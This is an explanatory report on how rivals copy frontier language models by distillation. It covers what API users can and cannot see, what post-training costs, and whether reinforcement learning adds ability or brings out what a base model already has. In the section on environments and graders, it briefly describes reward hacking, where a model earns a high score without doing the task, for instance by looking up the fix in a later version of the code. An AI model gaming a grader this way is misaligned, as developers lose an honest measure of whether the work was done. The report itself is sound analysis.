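# What copiers gain from a frontier model's post-training: reasoning traces, tool use, reward signals and safety behaviour

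## Post-training, distillation and what an outside user can see

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most capable models, called frontier models, come from a small number of developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other companies' software reaches these models through an API, which carries requests to the developer's servers and returns text. The model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model, stay on those servers, but a rival can collect the text and train its own model on it. This is today the main form of model extraction, the copying of a model's abilities by querying it and using its outputs, without obtaining its weights. What the rival gains depends on how much of the developer's training shows in the text.

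### How a developer makes a frontier model

Training begins with pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's pre-training data as a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The result of this stage is the base model, and all later training is post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) lists the usual post-training methods as supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and, in newer recipes, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards for reasoning, coding and tool use.

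A hypothetical coding request illustrates what post-training changes. A user writes that the function `median()` in `stats.py` gives wrong answers for lists of even length, and asks for a fix. A base model continues the text. Because a sentence like that often opens a forum post on the web, the model is likely to write more of the post, such as the user's version of Python and where the numbers come from. The base model may well have learned how to compute a median, and it can produce correct code if the user adds the words "Corrected version" and the first line of a function. But it has no settled tendency to carry out requests. A post-trained model with access to the user's files works through the problem, opens `stats.py`, runs the tests, changes the line that picks the middle element, runs the tests again and reports in two sentences what was wrong.

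In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gathers requests with good example responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses token by token.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example response. The model makes many attempts at the `median()` bug, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the reward signal, and whatever produces it is the grader. For a bug, the grader can be a program that runs the tests. For qualities that can't be checked mechanically, such as the clarity of an explanation, it is often another model following a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. An environment consists of the task, the software the model works in and the grader. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt (messages, tool calls, tool results and final outcome). RL also shapes the reasoning trace, the step-by-step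 text a model writes before its answer.

If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce, which is one reason researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that fixes the bug one time in ten has a pass@1 (ordinary accuracy) of 10%, but a pass@10 of about 65% if its attempts are independent.

Safety training uses the same tools to produce safety behaviour, which is conduct trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon. According to Anthropic, post-training aims to make the assistant's behaviour match the values in a written document, Claude's constitution, and paid workers contribute preference choices, safety evaluations and adversarial tests. External safeguards are protections outside the weights, such as input and output filters, monitoring and account bans. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are sold as separate products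 but have the same weights, so any difference between them comes from outside the weights. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted customers. Developers can also isolate the effect of safety behaviour, but only during training; Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without harmlessness training.

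### Distillation and its objective

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write out the common version. The copier sends the teacher queries $q_1, \dots, q_n$, stores the responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and adjusts the student $S$ to minimise

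$$\mathcal{L}(S) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|}\log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i,\, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

where $r_i^{(t)}$ is the $t$-th token of the $i$-th response and $P_S$ is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the query and the teacher's earlier tokens. Because of the minus sign, making the loss small means making the log-probability of the teacher's text large. A token to which the student already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. One to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. So training pushes hardest where the teacher wrote something the student would rarely have written.

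This is the same objective as in supervised fine-tuning. The only difference is that the example responses come from someone else's model instead of the copier's own writers.

The inner sum runs over whatever text the copier has. Ma and colleagues write a full response as $(s_1, \dots, s_k, a)$, reasoning steps followed by an answer. A copier with the whole sequence trains the student on every step, but if it has only $a$, the terms for $s_1$ to $s_k$ drop out of the sum and the training is answer-only. With the `median()` bug, $a$ might be one changed line and a short explanation, while the steps contain the diagnosis, including any wrong guesses the teacher abandoned.

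A developer distilling its own model can use more than text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for frontier developers, notes that authorised distillation can draw on the teacher's internal probabilities or hidden states, whereas unauthorised copiers often have nothing but outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a case of the richer kind. The developer, DeepSeek, trains separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each with supervised fine-tuning and then RL, and afterwards merges them into one model by "on-policy" distillation. The student writes its own text there, and at each position training reduces the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher,

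$$\sum_{v} P_S(v)\,\log\frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)}$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The teacher thus corrects the student on the student's own mistakes, and with a full set of probabilities where the text-only method has a single token. To compute this the developer needs $P_T$, the teacher's probabilities, for text the teacher never wrote. Someone who holds only the teacher's finished responses doesn't have them.

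Distillation is also a standard and legitimate technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three rival laboratories of misusing it, says so and adds that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and needs no training run, while a distiller trains its own model to reproduce some of the original's behaviour and ends up with different weights. Distillation also differs from older research that tried to recover the weights, also called parameters, through the API. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that online services that returned exact confidence scores let users copy simple models almost entirely. A logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers,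 has $d + 1$ unknown parameters if it takes $d$ inputs. Each confidence score yields one linear equation in those parameters, so $d + 1$ well-chosen queries are enough to recover them all.

Nothing like that works on all the weights of a large language model, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, up to a mathematical ambiguity that doesn't affect the outputs. The attack relied on token probabilities that the API exposed at the time, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards. It could not recover the earlier layers, which hold most of what a language model has learned. Today's copiers don't need either paper's method, because they want a model's abilities and can train on its text alone.

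### Artefacts and behaviour

After post-training, a developer has example responses, preference comparisons, environments, graders, rubrics and written policies, all stored as files and programs on its own servers. It also has a model whose behaviour any paying customer can observe in the outputs. Someone who copies the model by distillation can learn about the stored material only through that behaviour.

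Much of what a developer uses in post-training never reaches the user. If the developer had used something like the `median()` bug as an environment, it would have the broken code, the tests and the score of every attempt, including the failures. A customer who later sends in a similar bug sees only one competent repair. Nobody can tell from that repair which tests the grader ran or what the failed attempts looked like, or use it to score another model's attempt at a different bug. Even someone who stole the weights would not have the tests, the record of attempts or the scores.

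But besides imitating the repair, a copier can use the model in place of one of the developer's training artefacts. It can ask the model to grade attempts by the copier's student model, as Anthropic alleges one laboratory did. This gives the copier a working grader, but it has no way to check whether that grader agrees with the one the developer used in training.

Anthropic publishes exact specifications for a handful of common tools, such as those for running shell commands or editing files. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the company optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories using these specifications, so Claude calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than it does with equivalent custom tools. Outside users can see the specifications and Claude's tool calls, but not the trajectories used in training.

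Some developers do release training artefacts. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of fully open models and releases data from every stage of training, whereas an ordinary open-weight release contains only the finished model. Even closed companies may publish their written policies. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, but not the training data used to teach Claude to follow it.

### What reaches the user

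Four products of post-training are candidates for copying, and they differ a good deal in how much of each crosses the API.

| Asset | What the developer holds | What an API user sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | Full traces, plus the problems and checks behind the training | The answer, a count of reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary | The raw trace |
| Tool use | Environments and training trajectories, failures included | Each call to the user's own tools, its result and the final outcome | The reasoning between calls, the environments, the training trajectories |
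| Reward signals | Graders, rubrics, preference comparisons, scores | Nothing directly; a judgement if the user asks the model to grade something | The scores and graders from training |
| Safety behaviour | Policies, safety training data, external filters | Refusals, permitted answers, any published policy | The training data and the workings of the filters |

Tool calls are the most exposed because a language model never runs anything itself. As Anthropic explains, the model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, the customer's code carries out the operation, and the result goes back to the model. If the `median()` repair calls for a test run on the user's laptop, the laptop has to receive the command in a form it can execute, and the user can log it. A provider can't encrypt that step and still have a working product. Anthropic also runs some tools, such as web search,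 on its own servers. It doesn't have to expose those calls, but its API still shows what ran and what came back. Anthropic says customer-run tools make up the vast majority of tool-use traffic.

Providers can withhold a reasoning trace because the user's machine doesn't have to execute it, and the three largest American developers do so. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw text. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer Claude models return an empty field by default. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning tokens and provides summaries only to customers who opt in. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement. All three companies give the customer an encrypted version of the reasoning to send back with the next request so that the model can continue from it, and all three charge in full for the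 hidden tokens.

Hidden reasoning can make up most of the text a model generates. OpenAI says it ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. In a sample response that Google published, the model used 297 tokens on thoughts and 171 on visible output, so a copier training on that output alone would lose nearly two thirds of the terms in the distillation sum. Preventing copying is at least part of the reason for hiding the reasoning. OpenAI discards a conversation's stored reasoning when, for instance, the customer switches to a less capable model, and lists this among its safeguards against distillation. Users can see the raw trace of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which run on the user's own hardware. For companies that host these models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw trace, a feature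 OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer.

A copier can see refusals but can't always tell what produced them. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, small filter models that trigger on topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and on suspected distillation attempts. When a classifier triggers in the consumer app, an older Claude model answers and the user gets a notice. The API by default blocks the request and states a category of refusal, but customers can choose to have another model answer instead. Transcripts from such a product can therefore mix refusals that come from the model's weights, blocks that come from a filter, and answers from a weaker model than the one the copier set out to copy.

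## What developers spend on post-training

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2024, gives an unusually exact account of what one large model cost to train. It counts the hours used on Nvidia H800 graphics processors (GPUs) and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or $5.328 million. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours. Post-training took 5,000 hours, or $10,000, about 0.2% of the pre-training cost.

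The 5,000 GPU hours for DeepSeek-V3's post-training, priced at $10,000, don't include the training of DeepSeek's own R1-series model, from which V3 learned part of its reasoning by distillation. A rival that had to train its own teacher would spend more than $10,000 to repeat the work, and so would have more reason to copy it.

### Compute

DeepSeek later also published the cost of the R1 models, in the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). RL for R1-Zero, a first model that learned to reason without example responses, took 101,000 GPU-hours. Generating data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total of 147,000 hours is about 5.5% of V3's pre-training hours and comes to $294,000 at the same $2 rent. R1 starts from the V3 base model, so this is on top of the roughly $6 million spent on V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI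 Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

By December 2025 the share had about doubled again. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training compute budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. If the comparison is with V3's original pre-training run, that means over 266,000 GPU-hours, more than fifty times what V3's post-training used a year earlier. Part of the budget goes to models that customers never see. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in six domains with large-scale RL, an approach it later repeated for V4. The specialists wrote training data for the final model, which then went through thousands more steps of RL. In DeepSeek's view, too little post-training compute is also one of three reasons why open models trail closed ones on hard tasks, which suggests that it thinks closed developers spend more.

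*Olmo 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a second record. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of pre-training and 9 days of post-training on 1,024 H100 GPUs. After the first release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which improved the model further. The extension alone used about 113,000 GPU-hours, or some 11% of the roughly one million that went into the base model. V3's 0.2% therefore looks out of date, since it comes from the period before long RL runs.

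None of these models comes from the closed developers that most interest copiers, for which the public totals are far larger but much less detailed. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts the cost of serving paying customers and an upper estimate for free users, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That sum mixes pre-training, post-training and experiments. A split like V3.2's would put post-training at around half a billion dollars for the six months, but this is only an order-of-magnitude guess. Barber and Denain, in an article for the research institute Epoch AI, cite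 a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure.

### Environments and graders

Start-ups now sell environments to AI developers, so outsiders can learn the prices. Barber and Denain collected them by interviewing 18 people at environment start-ups and at large and small AI companies. Most tasks, each consisting of a prompt and its grader, cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software task can occasionally cost $20,000. The software around the task costs extra. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack.

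Much of the price goes toward checking. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the fix in a later version of the code. One founder said that closing such loopholes takes many iterations. Several interviewees also wanted tasks easy enough for the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a model learns nothing in RL from a task it always fails.

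Estimates of a single developer's annual spending are much less reliable. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year across vendors of coding and computer-use environments. Part of the gap may be because the larger figure was a plan and the smaller one covers only two kinds of vendor. Neither comes from Anthropic's accounts. Compute costs far more than environments on either estimate. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $7.3 billion in 2025, and its figures imply about $13.9 billion for the twelve months to June 2026. Spending $1 billion on environments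 would be about 7% of that later total.

A single task may cost more to make than the compute used to train on it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. Compute then costs $480 per task in one training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize, which builds environments, concludes that developers should pay more for good ones. But $15 looks more like a customer's price than a developer's own cost. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and at that margin the $2,400 falls to about $360. A carefully made task could cost more than that.

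Developers can get environments more cheaply by having models write them. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. At $200 to $2,000 apiece, buying 85,000 tasks would have cost between $17 million and $170 million, many times the compute bill for the whole model. For R1, DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition programming problems whose official tests were not public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that produced candidate tests, and DeepSeek kept the tests that known correct solutions passed and known wrong ones failed. The generated tasks may well be worse than bought ones (one of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained of buggy, useless website clones), but they show that developers can get tasks for less than the market price.

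### Expert-written data

The best-known seller of expert work is Mercor, which recruits professionals such as lawyers to write and grade training material. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the interviewer says Mercor's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. This figure overlaps with the spending above because Mercor also sells environments. It gives a rough idea of the market's size, but it covers all of Mercor's customers and so doesn't show how much any one developer spends.

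Model-written examples cost almost nothing by comparison. The main fine-tuning set for R1 holds 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek's $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data comes to just over a cent per example. To make the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt from a model that had been through a first stage of RL, and kept only the correct ones.

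Annotators also rewrote early reasoning traces in a more natural style. A model then imitated their rewrites, and people checked the results. R1's cost table counts only GPU time, so it leaves out the wages for this work.

### Safety training and testing

The same table doesn't list safety separately. R1's general RL data includes 12,000 questions about harmlessness and 66,000 about helpfulness, and DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for each. The final R1 run cost $82,000 and also covered mathematics, code and logic, so the compute for harmlessness was probably a small part of that.

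A developer that tests more heavily also has costs that would not appear in a table of training runs. Anthropic's paid adversarial testers and outside evaluators add labour costs, and external safeguards need staff and compute for as long as the product is on sale.

### Failed experiments and other missing costs

Developers also pay for runs they discard. *Olmo 3* describes this more openly than most reports. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights) in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This took about 37,000 GPU-hours, while a team that already knew the right setting would have needed 9,200. The final RL runs for the model's first release took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. The team explains that it has to find good settings by trial because the theory of post-training,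 and of RL in particular, is less developed.

Even this record omits the early work, when the team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one. The team's figure of $2.75 million for the 56 days also excludes any substantial research along the way. DeepSeek likewise prepared for R1 with experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using A100 chips left out of its table. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. That wide range suggests that a GPU-hour table does little to establish a project's total cost.

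Salaries are missing too. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus, as cited in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Many of them don't work on training, so the headcount can't be used to calculate the wage bill for post-training.

### The dispute over $5.6 million

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, called V3's headline total of $5.576 million misleading. They argue in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the figure omits the true cost of data that they say DeepSeek acquired through "extensive malicious distillation".

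The V3 report defines its well-known cost figure narrowly. It says that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms or data. The total is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price of $2 each. The agencies are therefore right that it omits data costs, such as human annotation or another company's model outputs, but it also omits every other cost except GPU rent. The report's list of exclusions mentions experiments on data but not buying data, so a reader could easily miss that omission.

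The models' release dates weaken the agencies' argument. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one that the advisory calls GPT-4 Mini were on sale in time for the V3 training run that cost $5.576 million. The V3 report appeared in December 2024, while Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The rest of the twelve could have contributed to later versions of V3, but the $5.576 million doesn't include the cost of those versions.

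The advisory's passage on DeepSeek gives no amount for the "true cost", and its size also depends on whose cost is meant. If it means what DeepSeek paid, the correction is probably small. The agencies say six companies together took billions of tokens, and at Mechanize's $15 per million, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of the disputed total. If it means what American developers spent to create the abilities behind those tokens, the sum could be enormous, but DeepSeek did not pay it. The second reading is more relevant to what a copier gains, but nobody has published a figure for it.

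### Cost to the maker and value to the copier

An asset's cost is a poor guide to what a copier can get out of it. For example, a copier doesn't need the $300,000 replica of Slack to record the finished model's steps, because a customer can do that in the real Slack. But a copier that wants to run its own RL on such tasks has to build or buy a replica and a grader.

DeepSeek spent about $10,000 generating R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples, once it had a base model and an RL-trained checkpoint to generate them with. It used the same examples to train six smaller models on Qwen and Llama bases, without any RL. Anyone with the text could do the same. Buying that much text from a model at $15 per million tokens would cost about $65,000, which is less than a quarter of what R1's post-training cost in GPU time and about 1% of the cost of R1 and V3 together. This assumes the model shows its full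 reasoning, as R1 does and the leading American models don't.

Prices for training environments give some evidence of how much developers value secrecy. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. The software is the same in both cases, so the buyer pays the difference to keep rivals from training on it. Rivals may still gain some of the skill the buyer's model learned there by distilling that model. Copiers may also prefer finished trajectories to environments. One founder said that trailing developers are more interested in supervised fine-tuning than in RL, because large-scale RL systems are hard to build and fine-tuning data is easy to add.

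A copier avoids only part of the expense of failed experiments. It gets the behaviour the developer kept after its trials without paying for those trials, and if it trains only by imitation, it also avoids the instability of RL. But it doesn't learn which training settings worked, and a different base model would need its own search for settings anyway.

The figures below are the best available for each item. They come from different companies and years, and some overlap, so they can't be added up to give a budget.

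| Cost item | Best figure | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training compute as a share of pre-training | 0.2% for V3, about 5.5% for R1, over 10% for V3.2 | Good for the runs counted: DeepSeek's own reports, with the first two shares calculated from GPU-hours |
| All training, research and internal compute at a frontier developer | At least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic) | Fair: an estimate by Tom's Hardware from a securities filing, with no split by stage |
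| Environments, per unit | $200 to $2,000 per task; $20,000 for a website replica; about $300,000 for a complex product | Fair: mostly anonymous interviews by Barber and Denain, plus SemiAnalysis |
| Environments, per developer per year | Tens of millions to over $1 billion (Anthropic) | Weak: an investor's partial estimate and a press report of a plan |
| Expert-written data and grading | $2 billion annual revenue rate at Mercor, all customers and products | Weak: an interviewer's remark |
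| Model-written examples | $10,000 for about 800,000 examples (R1) | Good, but GPU time only |
| Safety training | 12,000 harmlessness prompts (R1), without a separate price | Good for the count, which is only a rough guide to cost |
| Repeated and failed runs | About 37,000 GPU-hours for one four-way fine-tuning trial | Good: *Olmo 3*, though the model is far smaller than a frontier one |

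## Base-model text and post-trained text as training material

A post-trained model's text is far more useful than its base model's text to a copier that wants a skill the base model rarely gets right. The gap is small when the base model often succeeds, and a copier that can check answers may then not need the post-trained model at all. Most of the studies below compare the models themselves, not students trained on each model's text, so the size of the gap is partly calculated from the models' results rather than measured directly.

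### Bits per attempt and targets per trace

In pass-or-fail RL, every attempt ends in one of two outcomes. According to the essay *bits per sample*, the most a model can learn from one attempt is the entropy of that outcome,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the success rate. The limit is one bit, at a success rate of one half. At 1 in 1,000 it falls to about 0.011 bits. A success at that rate would carry about 10 bits, but the model nearly always fails, and an expected failure carries only 0.0014.

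A 10,000-token reasoning trace, by contrast, supplies 10,000 training targets, each with its own term in the distillation sum. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, an AI company that studies fine-tuning, estimates that RL provides roughly a thousand times less information per token when attempts run to thousands of tokens. It counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of R1-Zero, and therefore at most 5.3 million bits. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours for that run, so it got at most about 53 bits per GPU-hour. R1's fine-tuning set has 4.3 billion tokens, or about 800 targets for each of those bits. RL on agent tasks yields even less information per token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* guesses that one attempt at a task near the limit of a frontier model's ability takes over a million output tokens, which would mean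 less than one bit per million tokens.

These ratios overstate the value of a trace, because a target token is only something the student has to predict. If the student already gives each token a probability of 0.8, the 10,000 tokens carry about 3,200 bits, and many of those concern wording. In the `median()` repair, the student's loss might be as high on whether the teacher begins with "Looking at" or "I'll check" as on the index that fixes the bug, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the repair needed a given token.

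Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on school-level word problems, but let only a few parameters change, so training could store very little in the model. With 13 trainable parameters, RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%. They argue that fine-tuning must treat every token of an example as equally informative, whereas in RL, features unrelated to success average out over many attempts.

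Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the same untrained model scores 88.2% on the test in another of their experiments. Supervised fine-tuning also worked well once about a million parameters could change. A copier can train all of its model's parameters, so irrelevant tokens probably waste some compute but do little other harm. Still, the result shows that the number of tokens, or even of bits, is a bad measure of what a student learns. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, explains this in terms of signal and noise, arguing that RL delivers very few bits but that all of them concern success at the task.

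### What a correct trace costs

Suppose a copier wants one correct trace for a hard problem, and every attempt takes 10,000 tokens. A base model that solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 10 million tokens on average. A post-trained teacher that succeeds 80% of the time needs 12,500, so the base model uses 800 times as many. These numbers are invented, but the ratio depends only on the two success rates. At the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize assumed, the base model's trace would cost $150 and the teacher's 19 cents.

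A copier using the base model also needs a checker to find the one correct trace among a thousand attempts. Checkers make mistakes, which matter more when correct traces are rare. The last column below assumes a checker that accepts every correct trace and 1% of the wrong ones.

| Success rate | Tokens per correct trace | Correct share with no checker | Correct share of what the checker accepts |
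|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 5 (teacher) | 12,500 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 5 | 50,000 | 20% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.1% |

If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a checker that accepts only 1% of bad traces still leaves the copier with a set in which 91% of the traces are wrong. With the teacher's text, the copier could skip the checker and still have a mostly correct set.

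For a copier that samples from its own base model, everything depends on this selection. If a model trains on its own unfiltered text, the average update is zero:

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\nabla \log P(y) = \nabla \sum_y P(y) = 0$$

where $y$ runs over all the texts the model could write and $P(y)$ is the probability it gives each one. The probabilities always add up to one, so nothing pushes the model in any direction. Text from a different base model would change the student, but mainly toward that model's imitation of web text.

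A developer faces the same odds at the start of RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that with 64 attempts per task, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will get at least one success on only about 6% of tasks, and it learns nothing from the rest. Developers get around this by starting with easier tasks or by "mid-training", a late part of pre-training that uses examples resembling the target tasks. A copier who buys the finished model's traces skips these steps.

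### The case that post-training brings out existing ability

In this example, post-training may have taught the teacher something its base model lacked, or it may only have made a rare success common. In 2023, before today's reasoning models, Chunting Zhou and colleagues gave a strong version of the second view in *LIMA*. Under their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any RL, and judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. If the hypothesis held for everything a frontier model does, copiers would gain little from a rival's outputs, since anyone can write 1,000 good examples. But the result isn't much evidence about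 long proofs or a day's work in a code base, because the judges compared answers to everyday requests, where style counts for a lot.

An experiment from 2022 is closer to current practice. In *STaR*, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model write out reasoning for questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the cycle. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model scored 72.5%, compared with 60% for the same model trained on answers alone. No stronger model was used as a teacher, so the skill came from the model's own attempts and an answer key. DeepSeek built R1's reasoning examples with the same kind of filtering, though from a model that had already been through RL. The essay *How Can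 LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* says this kind of self-training works less well than RL in practice, but it reports no experiment of its own comparing them.

The main evidence for the "brings out" view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their RL-trained versions the same problems in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, with up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The mathematics models were mostly Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and the RL started directly from the base model. With one attempt, the RL-trained models outperformed the base models everywhere, in some cases by nearly 30%. The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On the Minerva mathematics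 benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. In a separate run that tracked one model during training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

With so many attempts, a model can guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such school word problems, and for 5 of 6 from the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition. The base model also assigned a fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

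Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefit of RL without any training. Their method samples whole answers from the base model in proportion to $P(y)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 4$, so that answers that were already likely become much more likely. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's word choice less random, instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, sharpening token by token picks the first opening 31% of the time, while sharpening whole answers picks it 57% of the time. The method approximates whole-answer sharpening by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer and usually keeping the version with the higher probability under the base model. It uses 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary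 sampling but needs no checker.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after RL. On HumanEval, a coding test on which the RL run had not trained, the method scored 57.3% and the RL-trained model 53.7%. Lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0% on MATH500, about two thirds of the gain from RL. The method's largest wins over RL came on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but the RL run had failed on that model, leaving its MATH500 score almost unchanged and lowering its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. The tests were also fairly easy for these models. A base model that gets half the problems right at the first try is far from the one-in-1,000 case, and its likeliest answers are often correct. If the model finds the right answer unlikely, the same sharpening would make that answer even less likely.

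Other work from 2026 reports similar findings. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis in which RL materially changed fewer than 3% of token positions, and the new token was always among the base model's top five. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL-trained models had a clear advantage at up to 64 attempts, but the advantage narrowed by 256. This suggests that RL made facts easier to recall and added few new ones.

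A "base model" may already have been trained on data that improves reasoning. Thinking Machines ran its main RL experiments on Llama because Qwen's developers had included pre-training data that improves mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what RL adds. Some of that data may have come from post-trained models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) notes that newer base models, such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, occasionally solve difficult tasks without worked examples in the prompt. As developers move reasoning data into earlier stages of training, more of a model's reasoning ability will appear to be latent in the base model.

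### Replies from 2025 and 2026

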